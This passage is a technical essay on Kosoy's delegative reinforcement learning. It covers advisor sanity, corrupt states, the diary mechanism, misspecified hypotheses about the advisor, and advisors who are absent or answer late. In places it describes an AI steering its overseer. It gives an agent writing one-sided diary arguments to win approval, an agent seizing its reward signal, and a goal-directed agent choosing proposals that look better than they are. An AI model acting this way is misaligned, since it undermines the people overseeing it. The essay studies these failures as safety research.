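Kosoy's version for finite MDPs counts time in each state instead of whole plans, so the result depends on the horizon. At a horizon of a billion rounds, the advisor of the ten-step machine spends about 8 percent of the discounted time with the machine running, so a limit of about 12 would allow the agent to run it almost constantly. At a million rounds, the limit would have to be about 11,000 to allow this.

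Limits on single steps leave more room for improvement, but harm can compound over many steps just as success can. One commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* considers quantilization safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but warns that repeating it over many steps could produce an AI that pursues its own ends through a series of human-like actions.

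A later proposal by Kosoy, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, is meant to prevent this by having a person regularly report how likely they are to succeed or fail if they continue alone. In the post's example, a person has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in the next hour. The AI draws five samples of what the person might do in that hour and carries out the one it expects to lead to the most optimistic report. This raises the risk to at most 5 percent. The AI then chooses again for the next hour, so it always works towards the person's next assessment rather than a distant goal of its own.

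Over ten such hours, the hourly risks would add up to about a 10 percent chance of a fatal mistake for the person alone, and the AI's chance could be as high as 40 percent. The AI should therefore take over only when the expected improvement outweighs the added risk, and it can judge this only if the person's reports are well calibrated.

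## Sound judgement in every state, including those the agent creates

In Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, a person has to assess, hour after hour, a situation that the AI has partly shaped. Ordinary DRL depends even more on this kind of judgement, because Kosoy's agent may hand control to the advisor in the middle of a plan that the agent began and the advisor may not understand.

### Where the requirement becomes doubtful

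The objection to this requirement has five steps:

1. The theorem holds only if the advisor is sane in every state the agent might reach.
2. The agent reaches states that the advisor would hardly ever reach alone, because it strings together good actions that the advisor takes only occasionally.
3. People judge well only when they understand their situation.
4. People understand the results of their own plans better than the results of a more capable agent's plans.
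5. An advisor can therefore be sane in every familiar state and still fail in some states the agent reaches, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

As long as the agent has not ruled out the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the advisor might have taken in the same state. The advisor could have produced the same history by chance, so it would apparently be enough for the proof to define sanity only over such histories. But that chance can be tiny. In the ten-step machine from the previous section, the advisor alone reaches the tenth step in one attempt in a billion, while the agent reaches it in every run, after about 90 requests.

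Suppose this advisor is sound at the first nine steps but can't tell the right letter from the wrong one at the tenth, where it presses each with probability 0.1. In a million rounds alone, it has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of wrecking the machine, so someone watching would almost certainly miss the flaw. But the agent goes to the tenth step and delegates until the advisor presses a letter. In half of all runs, that letter is the wrong one and wrecks the machine. An advisor's record when working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will do alongside the agent.

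### The half-built reactor

In July 2018 the researcher Jessica Taylor asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that the advisor avoids catastrophes and sometimes acts optimally. Whether an action is catastrophic depends partly on how the AI makes decisions and models the world, so the advisor would have to understand a good deal about both. Taylor asked whether Kosoy was relying on a high degree of transparency, or on a bootstrapping process like Paul Christiano's ALBA, in which trusted systems help train slightly more capable ones.

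Kosoy attributed the difficulty to hidden reasoning. A person's next action depends on what they have been thinking as well as on what they can see. Theorists usually ignore the thoughts, because the visible history determines how likely each train of thought is. That is acceptable if limits on computation are set aside, but inferring the thoughts from the history can take an impossible amount of computation. So even if the AI behaved exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor might not be able to take over halfway.

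For example, a surgeon may keep a mental count of the swabs inside a patient. If a robot places six swabs exactly as the surgeon would have and then hands control back, the surgeon won't know the count and may close the wound too soon. Operating teams avoid this by writing the count on a board. Kosoy proposes a similar remedy, in which the advisor would keep a "diary" of their reasoning and the AI would have to maintain it too.

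Taylor replied that this covered only part of the problem. The agent might be building a nuclear reactor, and the advisor might not know how reactors work. Such an advisor may make sane choices when acting alone and still make a fatal one when the agent hands over a half-built reactor.

### Doing nothing one does not understand

Rohin Shah, who had summarised DRL in a newsletter on AI alignment, raised a similar case in June 2019. An AI has learned that its reward comes from making paperclips. It builds a complicated gadget, which the advisor doesn't realise is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips without further help. Shah offered this as an example of a nearest unblocked strategy, where an agent that cannot use one harmful plan finds a similar one that nobody has thought to block.

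Kosoy answered that the advisor would not do anything weird and complicated that they didn't understand, so the AI could not do it either. The argument resembles a proof by induction. The advisor starts in a situation they understand and takes only actions whose results they will also understand. The agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, so neither of them ever reaches a situation that the advisor doesn't understand. Neither would start building the reactor, so the advisor would never have to take over a half-built one.

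This makes the assumption much more plausible. The advisor only has to refuse to start a reactor and doesn't need to know how to run one. Refusing later may not work, because a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and can destroy itself if left alone. With the nanorobot, the advisor can wait until the device is ready and then decline to switch it on, because no fatal step has occurred as long as someone can still take it apart.

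The rule is harder to follow when actions are small. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes pictures the shared actions as keystrokes, which a person types and an AI sends through software. The agent's check depends on the present state, so the agent can't use a familiar keystroke if it would send the nanorobot's design to a factory and the advisor would not press it there. But the advisor has to recognise that this keystroke matters in a way the thousands before it did not, and someone who understands each keystroke may still not understand their combined effect.

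### Corrupt states

Kosoy had already defined a condition with the same inductive structure, called local sanity, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. It allows for corrupt states, where the reward signal or the advisor is no longer reliable. According to *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a state could be corrupt because someone has sabotaged the channel between a human advisor and the AI, manipulated the advisor, or replaced them. Kosoy has since counted situations beyond human comprehension, where judgement fails critically, as a special case of corrupt states.

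An advisor is locally ε-sane if there is a set of uncorrupt states, including the starting state, in each of which the advisor is sane in the ordinary sense and meets two further conditions:

- No action the advisor might take has any chance of leading to a corrupt state.
- At least one near-optimal action is certain to avoid corruption.

In corrupt states the advisor may do anything. The proof replaces all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single state that has a reward of 0 and no exit. A locally sane advisor is fully sane in this altered environment, so the original theorem applies at the same rate. The result also holds in the real environment, which can't give less reward than the altered one because no reward is below 0.

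The hypotheses must assign the same rewards in uncorrupt states but may assign different rewards in corrupt ones. This version can therefore tolerate a reward function that is wrong only in corrupt states. A state in which the world is being turned into paperclips would count as corrupt.

Shah doubted that this was much progress if the guarantee depended on the advisor never exploring any state where the agent could hack its reward. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which it has scrambled someone's brain to make them give high rewards, and Shah agreed that it should not. On Kosoy's account, an agent that seizes control of its reward may look hostile, but it also lacks information, because its own observations don't reveal which states are corrupt. The advisor supplies that information by avoiding those states.

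Under local sanity, the advisor doesn't have to judge well in every state. If the designer classes any reactor beyond the advisor's understanding as corrupt, the advisor doesn't need to be able to run one. But the advisor has to recognize the limits of their understanding in advance and never cross them. The second condition also requires the best long-run reward to be achievable within those limits. If the best plan requires such a reactor, the condition fails, and a guarantee could at most compare the agent with the best plan the advisor can follow.

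The first condition is extremely strict because it covers accidents as well as choices. If the advisor had even a one in a billion chance per round of a stroke that impaired their judgement, no set of states would qualify. Kosoy understandably called the definition unrealistic for humans.

### Corruption by degrees

Local sanity also requires a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states, but real corruption seldom has one. Suppose an advisor's judgement declines in a hundred tiny steps as they come to rely on the agent. Wherever the line is drawn, a real person seems unlikely to meet the requirement. If the first step crosses it, the advisor must never take that step, although they would hardly notice it. If the ninetieth step crosses it, an advisor who has taken 89 must still be as reliable as on the first day.

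The earlier theory, in which only the advisor sees the rewards, has a version that allows for degrees of corruption. The theory's first treatment of corruption required the advisor to behave as if the agent would follow the worst possible policy from the moment of corruption on. Kosoy considered this much too strong, since by then the agent might know enough to detect the corruption and manage without advice. A follow-up from November 2017, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, separates the losses that guide the advisor's choices from the true losses. A partly corrupted advisor may underrate every later loss by some fixed amount, provided that it overrated the losses from the steps that led to the corruption by enough to offset the total underrating.

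If a corrupted advisor underrates each loss by a tenth of one round's reward, the errors add up to about a tenth of all attainable utility over a whole horizon. At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, with the borderline β of 100, the advisor must be at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely to take a single corrupting step than their favourite action. If the corruption happens gradually over a hundred steps, the same total penalty can be spread across them, so each step need only be about 10 percent less likely than the favourite.

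The advisor must feel this slight aversion at every one of the hundred steps, and people who drift into bad judgement often feel none. The published DRL theorems have no graded version. Kosoy acknowledged to Shah that the model was extremely simplified here, and hoped that limiting how far the agent departs from the advisor would make corruption accumulate only slowly.

### The diary

A rule against doing anything one doesn't understand would be very restrictive by itself. Nobody had discovered the neutron or nuclear fission by 1930, so an advisor from that year could not have understood a nuclear reactor, and an agent with that advisor could never have built one. Kosoy expects the diary to relax this restriction. The advisor acts on complicated plans only after setting out the reasoning, so the agent must do the same, in terms the advisor would understand and find convincing.

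This needs no new mechanism, because the diary is part of the environment and writing in it is an ordinary action. With an empty diary, the advisor would never add the next part to a reactor, so the agent can't either. Once the diary contains a good explanation, the advisor might add the part, and the agent's check then allows the agent to add it. The designer may need to build the rules for using the diary into the agent's prior beliefs, along with an assumption that writing in it has no side effects on the world.

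Taylor objected that having the AI write down its plans is essentially transparency under another name. Kosoy accepted that one could call it that, but found it interesting that the transparency would come from DRL itself, given only a diary, and not from separate techniques. The transparency would be limited, however, because the agent has to write what the advisor might have written in support of the plan, which need not describe the computation that led the agent to choose it.

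The diary seems a good partial remedy for the problem of hidden reasoning. It lets the advisor resume a plan without reconstructing the thoughts behind it, as the board does for the swabs. But it can hold only what people can put into words, and part of Kosoy's case for learning from an advisor was that much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to spell out. The diary also remains a sketch until it gets the formal analysis Kosoy said it deserved, with the advisor modelled as a second learning agent.

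The assumption of no side effects is also hard to reconcile with the diary's purpose, because an entry is useful only if it changes what the advisor is willing to do. The theory can represent that change as a new state in which the same fixed policy recommends something else. But if the entry changes the advisor in a lasting way, for example by wearing down their caution, it has corrupted them.

### One-sided arguments

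Once the diary is part of the state, "every state" includes every possible diary, so a sane advisor must avoid traps after reading anything they might have written themselves, however misleading. In 2018 Kosoy applied this idea to an AI that proposes changes to its own code. The advisor would approve a change only if it came with a written explanation of why it was safe and worthwhile. Kosoy expected the explanation to be honest because it would be one the advisor might have written. By the time of the exchange with Shah a year later, Kosoy considered this only a partial defence, because the AI could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of for a position and none of the arguments against it.

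Such an entry gets through easily. Suppose there are six good arguments for a plan and six against, and the advisor, thinking alone, would come up with each of them half the time. The advisor would write all six in favour and none against about once in 4,096 entries. Because that probability is positive, the original check lets the agent write this entry every time, and every sentence in it may be true. If the agent could make any whole entry at most 20 times as likely as it would be from the advisor alone, it could write this one only about one time in 205.

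Tighter limits also rule out good ideas. An explanation might need five insights in a row, each of which the advisor would have one time in a hundred, given the ones before. The advisor would write the whole explanation about once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that checks each step against a threshold of 0.001 could write it on its first attempt, but the same check would also allow five tempting mistakes in a row with the same probabilities. A limit on whole entries would block both, because the probability that an advisor would write something measures how naturally it comes to them, which is only loosely related to whether it is true.

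Something else therefore has to separate good explanations from bad ones. Kosoy told Shah about a research direction based on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge. An opponent could supply the six missing arguments, but the judge would still have to weigh them correctly. Shah thought the approach seemed good, but no theorem had shown that it works.

Kosoy also outlined a protocol called learning by teaching, which would let people use ideas they could not have found alone. One person, the operator, acts in the world while another, the advisor, gives advice. The AI can take over either role. As advisor, it might offer the operator answers to a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and learn from which answers the operator accepts. Some advice could do the operator irreversible harm, so the AI would learn from the human advisor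 what is safe to say. The safety clause then also applies to what the advisor says, and it becomes relevant to test by experiment how far AI systems can sway people.

### Compared with reviewing every action

Shah also asked whether DRL adds any safety beyond what a person could provide by reviewing everything the AI does, or just makes such a review less work. Kosoy answered that the current version more or less does the latter, but that one should imagine a rather conservative reviewer. With the proposed limit on departures from the advisor's policy, DRL would no longer be a review in the usual sense.

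In the toy problem with a horizon of 10,000 rounds, a reviewer would have to check 10,000 actions, while the advisor answers about 100 requests. For the same total effort, the advisor could spend a hundred times as long on each one. With the ten-step machine, the requests stop once the machine is running.

The nanorobot example illustrates what Kosoy means by a conservative review. A reviewer who blocks only what looks harmful would approve the gadget, because nothing about it looks wrong. DRL instead depends on whether the advisor might have taken the action themselves, and a careful person would not switch on a gadget they couldn't explain. A human reviewer could apply that standard too, and would also see each action before it happened. A DRL agent takes most of its actions without asking, based on its hypotheses about what the advisor would do, so the full review is safer if those hypotheses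 are wrong.

Delegation may have a safety advantage over review that Kosoy did not mention in reply to Shah. A reviewer sees a proposal the agent has chosen, and a capable agent with the wrong goal could choose proposals that look better than they are. In the basic version of DRL, the agent asks for help without proposing an action, so the advisor decides without knowing what the agent wanted to do. The diary removes part of this protection because the advisor reads the agent's case for its plan before choosing.

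## What the advisor believes and what the agent must know about the advisor

An advisor who chooses without hearing the agent's proposal can rely only on their own knowledge, and the theorem assumes they know a lot. Kosoy defines sanity in terms of the true environment, so an action that leads to a trap violates the safety clause even if the advisor had good reasons for it. The agent also needs a correct description of how the advisor behaves. Either the advisor or the agent can lack the knowledge they need while the other has it. For example, an advisor who knows where every trap is can still lead the agent into one if the agent is wrong about how the advisor behaves.

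### Why the advisor has to know

An advisor who knew nothing about A and B could satisfy the safety clause by always resting, but could not satisfy the optimality clause. A sane advisor has to take A sometimes if it is good and never if it is the trap. The two worlds look identical until somebody acts, so only an advisor who already knows which world it is in can behave this way.

If nobody knows it, the agent again faces the toy problem without an advisor, where no policy averages more than 0.5 across the two worlds. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, in general, prior knowledge about the world limits the utility anyone can guarantee. It then proposes the more modest goal that the AI should do at least as well as is possible given what its designer knows.

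### A guarantee relative to the advisor's beliefs

Corollary 1 of the 2017 post meets this goal in theory. The advisor no longer has to know the true environment. Instead they have a belief b, which is a probability distribution over environments, and they act approximately rationally given b. The agent's prior must satisfy a calibration condition for every belief b and environment μ:

P(the environment is μ | the advisor's belief is b) = b(μ)

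If this agent learned that its advisor was 90 percent sure of something, it would become 90 percent sure of it too. By the corollary, the agent's expected utility approaches the highest that any policy could achieve as the horizon grows, with both calculated using b.

The proof treats b as a single environment in which a world is drawn from b before play begins. The advisor acts rationally in this mixed environment, so by the post's main theorem, an agent can learn to do well in it. Because of the calibration condition, the agent's prior over real environments is equivalent to a prior over mixed ones. The last step uses a general result from the same post that if some policy can learn every environment in a countable set, so can an agent that maximises expected utility under a prior covering the set.

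A second corollary applies when an agent could learn, without any advice, all the environments the advisor considers possible. The agent then approaches the true optimum in each of them, not just the best average.

Kosoy proved both corollaries only for the 2017 advisor, whose most likely action must be optimal, in this case according to the advisor's own beliefs. The theorem for a merely sane advisor requires a Markov decision process, and the mixed environment isn't one, because the agent cannot see which world was randomly chosen. Kosoy has suggested that the same idea would work in environments the agent only partly observes, but the published theorem does not cover them.

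### A confident mistake

Suppose the advisor is 99 percent sure that A is good, but A is the trap. At long horizons the possible policies are worth about:

| Policy | Utility by the advisor's beliefs | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0.99 | 0 |
| Rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take B | 0.01 | 1 |

The advisor prefers A. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds and the borderline β of 100, they take it in about 51 percent of requests, so they enter the trap after two requests on average. The agent's real regret is close to 1, the worst possible, but its regret by the advisor's beliefs is close to 0 because taking A was the best plan given those beliefs. The corollary holds even though the agent is in the trap forever.

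An advisor who thinks A and B are equally likely to be the trap would rest, and so would the agent. The belief-relative guarantee also holds in this case, with a real regret of 0.5.

The corollary doesn't require the advisor's beliefs to be accurate. The calibration condition restricts only what the agent expects, and the guarantee relative to b holds even if that expectation is wrong. But accuracy affects how well the agent does. If advisors who are 99 percent sure are right 99 percent of the time, the agent gets about 0.99 on average across such cases. If they are right 70 percent of the time, it gets about 0.7, which is still better than resting. If they are right less than 50 percent of the time, the agent would have done better never to ask.

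### Whether a designer can ask for more

Kosoy calls optimality relative to the advisor's beliefs "arguably the best we can expect". This is right for a designer who is also the advisor and has no other source of information, because that designer would expect no other machine to do better in the long run. The guarantee also allows for learning. If a harmless test could reveal which action is the trap, the best plan given the advisor's beliefs would usually include the test.

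But the calibration condition assumes that the agent knows nothing relevant that the advisor doesn't. Suppose the advisor is 70 percent sure that A is good, and the agent has read a wiring diagram that is nine times as likely if B is good. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 7 to 27, so the probability that A is good is only 21 percent. An agent that pooled the evidence would take B, with an expected value of 0.79, while one that deferred to the advisor would take A, with an expected value of 0.21.

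Theorists have studied how two such parties could pool what they know. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a person and a model take turns predicting the day's outcome. Each must be unbiased given only its own current prediction and the other's latest one, a much weaker requirement than full Bayesian rationality. On all but a fraction d of days, their predictions then come within e of each other after at most 1/(e²d) rounds, so agreement within 0.1 on 90 percent of days takes at most 1,000 rounds. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses similar conversations to combine the two parties' information. Its proof relies on each round of substantial disagreement reducing the squared error of the predictions, which cannot continue for long.

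So a designer can reasonably ask for more than the advisor's beliefs. But these protocols check predictions against outcomes over many days, and nobody can build that track record for a trap that ends everything the first time, unless similar but survivable cases exist elsewhere.

### The agent's picture of the advisor

Realizability is the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis in DRL gives exact probabilities for both the environment and the advisor, so a hypothesis that describes A and B correctly but gets the advisor's habits wrong doesn't count as true.

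For example, suppose the two machines behind A and B each have a gauge. Checking a gauge is harmless and gives the same reward as resting. The agent has learned that its advisor often checks the gauge on the good machine before using it. A colleague then takes over from the advisor. The colleague knows equally well that A is good, but prefers to check the gauge on the dangerous machine to make sure it is off.

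| | Rest | Check A's gauge | Check B's gauge | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1: A is good | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2: B is good | 0.94 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| The colleague (A is good) | 0.94 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

The colleague is sane. When the agent delegates, the colleague checks B's gauge before taking A five times in six. Hypothesis 1 gave this check a probability of zero, so once the agent sees it, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of hypothesis 1 to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. That leaves only hypothesis 2. Every action the agent would now choose passes the safety check, so it takes B without asking the colleague. It ends up in the trap in 83 percent of runs.

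The same thing could happen without a change of staff if the original advisor grew tired and careless about which gauge they checked, or learned a better routine. A change the agent can predict is less of a problem. In the 2017 setting, the advisor's policy may depend on the whole history, so a hypothesis can describe someone who tires after fifty requests. In the later setting, the policy depends only on the current state, but the designer can include the time on duty in the state. The theorem does not cover a change that none of the hypotheses predicts.

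One possible repair is to avoid giving any hypothesis zero weight. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) does this for a learner that infers from examples what counts as a good answer. If the demonstrator may be suboptimal, one contradictory example is not enough to rule out a hypothesis, so the learner only lowers that hypothesis's weight. The learner's regret then grows with the square root of the demonstrator's total shortfall.

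This helps less with the gauges. Suppose each hypothesis gives the expected gauge a probability of 0.045 and the other 0.005, the advisor has the reverse habit, and the agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below 1 percent. The agent still enters the trap in about 52 percent of runs, compared with less than 0.1 percent if the advisor has the expected habit. Each check of the wrong gauge shifts the odds against the true hypothesis by a factor of nine, so three net checks are enough for the agent to discard it.

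### Shah's objection

In the 2019 exchange about the nanorobot, Rohin Shah suggested that the main difficulty was having the right set of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that the set should ultimately be something like the universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and favours simple ones, or whatever a computationally efficient general intelligence would use instead. On this view, DRL needs no prior beyond the good one that any capable AI would need.

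Shah doubted this because he expected many more hypotheses to produce capable behaviour than to produce behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior. Kosoy answered that any AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of the world, including people. Having to model the advisor as well should not make its task much harder, although it does weaken the regret bound.

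If the agent considers 1,000 environments and 1,000 possible advisors for each, N rises from a thousand to a million. Kosoy's bound grows with N to the power 1.5, so it becomes more than 30,000 times larger, and a designer would need a horizon about 10¹⁸ times longer to make up for this.

Kosoy's reply makes it plausible that a capable agent would predict its advisor well, but the theorem has a stronger requirement, that the true policy be on the list. In the gauge example, the agent's model is right about the advisor in 95 percent of rounds, which would be excellent for most purposes, yet the agent usually ends up in the trap. Prediction errors do little harm when the agent can learn from them, but this error determines whether the agent asks before taking an irreversible step.

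Shah's concern also affects a benefit that Kosoy claimed for delegation in the same exchange. A rich prior may contain hypotheses that predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then mislead the agent. At that moment they conflict with the true hypothesis about what is safe, so the agent asks its advisor and discards them. This works only if the prior includes the true hypothesis and the agent has not already discarded it.

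### Hypotheses that leave the advisor's habits open

Kosoy's later research treats realizability as a separate problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that none of a learner's hypotheses describes the real world, which is far more complex than any model. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people only by a set of possible distributions, and their behaviour may depend on earlier dealings with the robot in ways that are hard to predict.

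In this framework, each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each action. Nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may change each round and depend on the past. Regret compares the learner's reward with the best reward the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis but not nature's choices.

This idea would solve the gauge problem. The first hypothesis could state that A is good and that the advisor takes A with probability at least 0.01, never takes B, and otherwise does anything. The second would swap A and B. Both would contain little more than the definition of sanity. Checking a gauge would then not be evidence for either hypothesis. The agent would wait until the advisor took A, which needs about 100 requests instead of the 17 it would need if it could trust the gauges, and it would never enter the trap.

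The published theorems do not yet go this far. Appel and Kosoy's result for environments with states is for the episodic setting, where each episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) gave an efficient algorithm for a special case without states, where the rewards and constraints are linear, and proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard.

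Kosoy and Pathak also describe a deeper difficulty, the grain-of-truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each learn to play well against every strategy in some class. The strategy that does this may itself lie outside the class, and then at least one of them faces an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes. Finding a natural, general class that avoids this remains an open problem. DRL avoids the grain-of-truth problem by assuming that the advisor follows a fixed policy, but the problem would return if a real advisor studied the agent and adapted to it.

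### Helpers who are wrong or still learning

Recent theory on learning from people often allows for an imperfect model of the person, and the resulting loss grows with the size of the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for an expert who pursues a slightly wrong reward, or who acts with more or less randomness than the learner assumes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies an imitator that can stop when it might be about to depart from the expert. One term in its regret bound is the largest possible loss multiplied by the probability that even the best policy available to the imitator departs from the expert at some point in a run. A small probability therefore adds little to the bound unless that loss is very large. Kosoy's theorem has no comparable term, and gives no guarantee when the advisor's true policy is missing from the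 list.

However, the loss is not always proportionate to the error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in a model of someone's behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the rewards inferred from it. A DRL agent is less exposed to this problem because it observes the rewards, but it still has to infer from the advisor's behaviour where the traps are.

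Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still learning and whose rewards the observer cannot see. If the person's average regret vanishes over time, the observer can do nearly as well by copying the person's latest action in each state. The observer's total loss is at most the person's regret plus one for each state. But no method can reliably recover how much better one action is than another. They define regret by replaying the whole episode from the beginning, so the average regret of a learner with a fixed chance of falling into a trap would not vanish. The person may still be learning which harmless actions are best, but must avoid the traps from the start.

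*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for a group of experts whose reliability changes over time, for example because of fatigue. The algorithm sends each case either to a classifier or to an expert, and its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). It tracks the experts partly by choosing at random in a small share of rounds. That works in classification, where a wrong answer counts against only one round, but in the toy problem a random choice could be the trap.

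### When ε and δ are unknown

Kosoy's algorithm uses ε to choose which action to intend, and the best settings for η and the interval length also depend on ε. With a short list of fully specified advisors, setting ε requires no extra knowledge, because the designer can read the smallest ε off the list. But if the list is meant to cover advisors of every level of competence, the designer must separately decide how incompetent an advisor the agent should allow for.

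Kosoy told Michael Cohen in 2021 that a designer who doesn't know ε can replace it with a guess that depends on the horizon H. The guess must fall to zero as H grows, so that it eventually drops below the true value. It must also fall more slowly than 1/H, or the agent might have to wait a whole horizon for one good action. Regret still goes to zero as H grows, but the designer no longer has a numerical bound for any particular horizon.

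If, for example, the designer guesses that ε is 1/√H and its true value is 0.001, the guess is too high at every horizon below a million rounds, and the theorem gives no guarantee there. Without knowing ε, the designer cannot tell when the horizon is long enough for the guarantee to hold. At longer horizons, the bound shrinks with the eighth root of the horizon instead of the fourth, so halving the bound takes a horizon 256 times longer instead of 16 times longer.

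The same method is dangerous if the advisor sometimes slips. Suppose the advisor takes the trap action once in 10,000 requests, and the designer sets θ, the threshold that has to lie between δ and ε, to half the guess for ε. At horizons above 25 million rounds, θ is lower than the slip rate, so the agent acts without asking and enters the trap half the time, as it did with the original check. To prevent this, the designer has to stop lowering θ, which requires knowing an upper limit on δ.

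Cohen's imitation method also has a parameter, but according to Cohen, setting it only requires the programmers to guess how much prior probability the agent gives to the truth. They don't need to know how often the demonstrator falls into any particular trap.

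## An advisor who is always available

An agent can correct its beliefs about its advisor only by asking, and in Kosoy's model the advisor answers every request before anything else in the environment changes. A real advisor may miss some requests at random, answer late, have time for only a fixed number of questions, or leave for good. The harm from each depends mainly on whether the agent has something safe to do without advice.

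### What happens when nobody answers

The definition of the delegation action ⊥ guarantees that the advisor always answers, and it attaches no penalty to delegating. The proof's count of delegations relies on this guarantee, because the agent would learn nothing from an unanswered request. The model also has no rule for a round in which nobody acts, so a designer who allows for unanswered requests has to add one.

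That rule can matter more than how often the advisor is away. Suppose the software carries out the agent's intended action whenever nobody responds. In the toy problem, that action is equally likely to be A or B until the agent knows which is good. If the advisor is present 90 percent of the time and takes the good action in 1 percent of the requests they answer, the first unanswered request usually comes long before the first useful answer. The agent then enters the trap in about 46 percent of runs. If the advisor is present 99 percent of the time, the agent still enters it in about 25 percent of runs. If the software rests instead when nobody responds, the agent never enters the trap.

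### Random absence

Let q be the probability that the advisor is present in any given round, independently of all other rounds. If the agent rests whenever nobody answers, it needs 1/(qε) rounds on average to see the good action, instead of 1/ε. Each extra round costs 0.5. With ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the results are:

| q | Average rounds until the advisor takes the good action | Regret |
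|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.25 |

For any fixed q above zero, regret still falls to zero as the horizon grows.

The same holds well beyond the toy problem, and this follows from the definition of sanity. We can treat the advisor and the resting rule as a single combined advisor, who follows the advisor's policy with probability q and otherwise takes a default action. If the default is safe in every state, the combined advisor never enters a trap. It also takes some optimal action with probability above qε. It is therefore qε-sane, and Kosoy's theorem applies with qε in place of ε. In the toy problem, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the regret bound by only about 1.8.

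This argument works only if the default is safe under every hypothesis, so the agent must know from the start that the default is safe. q must also stay above zero in every state, and its lowest value determines the bound. An advisor who sleeps at night fails this condition if the state includes the time of day, because the combined advisor then always rests at night. The toy agent would rest until morning, so the theorem's condition seems stronger than necessary here.

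### When the agent cannot wait

Without "rest", the agent in the toy problem has to take A or B in the first round. Only one of these is safe. A sane advisor who is present takes it, so the agent learns which action is safe from a single answer. If the advisor is absent, the agent has to guess, with a 1/2 chance of entering the trap. Its regret is about (1 − q)/2, which is 0.05 for q = 0.9, and a longer horizon does not reduce it.

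The risk grows with the number of answers the agent needs. In the ten-step machine, the button that returns to the first step is a safe default. Without that button, the agent needs ten answers in ten rounds, and if the advisor is present 99 percent of the time, the agent has about a 5 percent chance of wrecking the machine.

Even a short grace period helps a great deal. Suppose the agent can rest at first but has to choose between A and B by round w, and the advisor takes the good action whenever they are present. The chance of no answer within w rounds is (1 − q)^w:

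| q | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 percent | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 1 in 1,024 | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 90 percent | 35 percent | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |

The chance of the trap is half of each figure. If the advisor is present half the time, 29 rounds are enough to bring that chance below one in a billion.

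These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, an advisor who rests 99 percent of the time until the deadline wastes most of the grace period. With q = 0.5 and w = 100, the agent then reaches the end without a useful answer about 30 percent of the time. Second, real absences are seldom independent. Someone who sleeps eight hours a day is available two thirds of the time. If a round lasts a minute, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 59,000 that ten minutes pass without an answer, but for a request at a random time the true chance is about one in three.

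Waiting can also be possible but dangerous. In one version of the toy problem, each round of rest carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of an outside disaster until someone takes the good action. The disaster comes before the good action in about 1 percent of runs when the advisor is always present, 9 percent when q = 0.1, and 50 percent when q = 0.01. Resting is then not safe in the original sense, so the argument about the combined advisor fails. Kosoy's theorem in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* allows for such waiting, but the agent still faces the risk for as long as it waits.

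A designer can relax the assumption that the advisor is always available if the agent has a default action it knows is safe, but not if waiting is fatal. Kosoy's examples include both kinds of situation. A spacecraft in cruise can usually wait a day for instructions, but one that is about to land can't. A surgeon can postpone the first incision but can't pause for long with an artery open.

An agent can reduce this risk by entering such situations only while its advisor is on duty. Suppose the advisor is present 90 percent of the time but works in long shifts, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving in any round. If the agent waits somewhere safe until a shift begins, its risk in the problem without "rest" falls from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. Checking first that the advisor is present does not help if absences are independent from round to round. The agent also cannot get the answer in advance,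 because it can only use ⊥ to ask for an action in the present state.

### Late answers

In the toy problem, how much a delay increases regret depends on whether the agent can send a new request before the last answer arrives. Suppose each answer takes 50 rounds. An agent that sends one request every round loses only 50 extra rounds of rest, and its regret at a horizon of 10,000 is about 0.007. If it has to wait for each answer before sending the next request, its 100 requests take about 5,100 rounds, and its regret is about 0.17.

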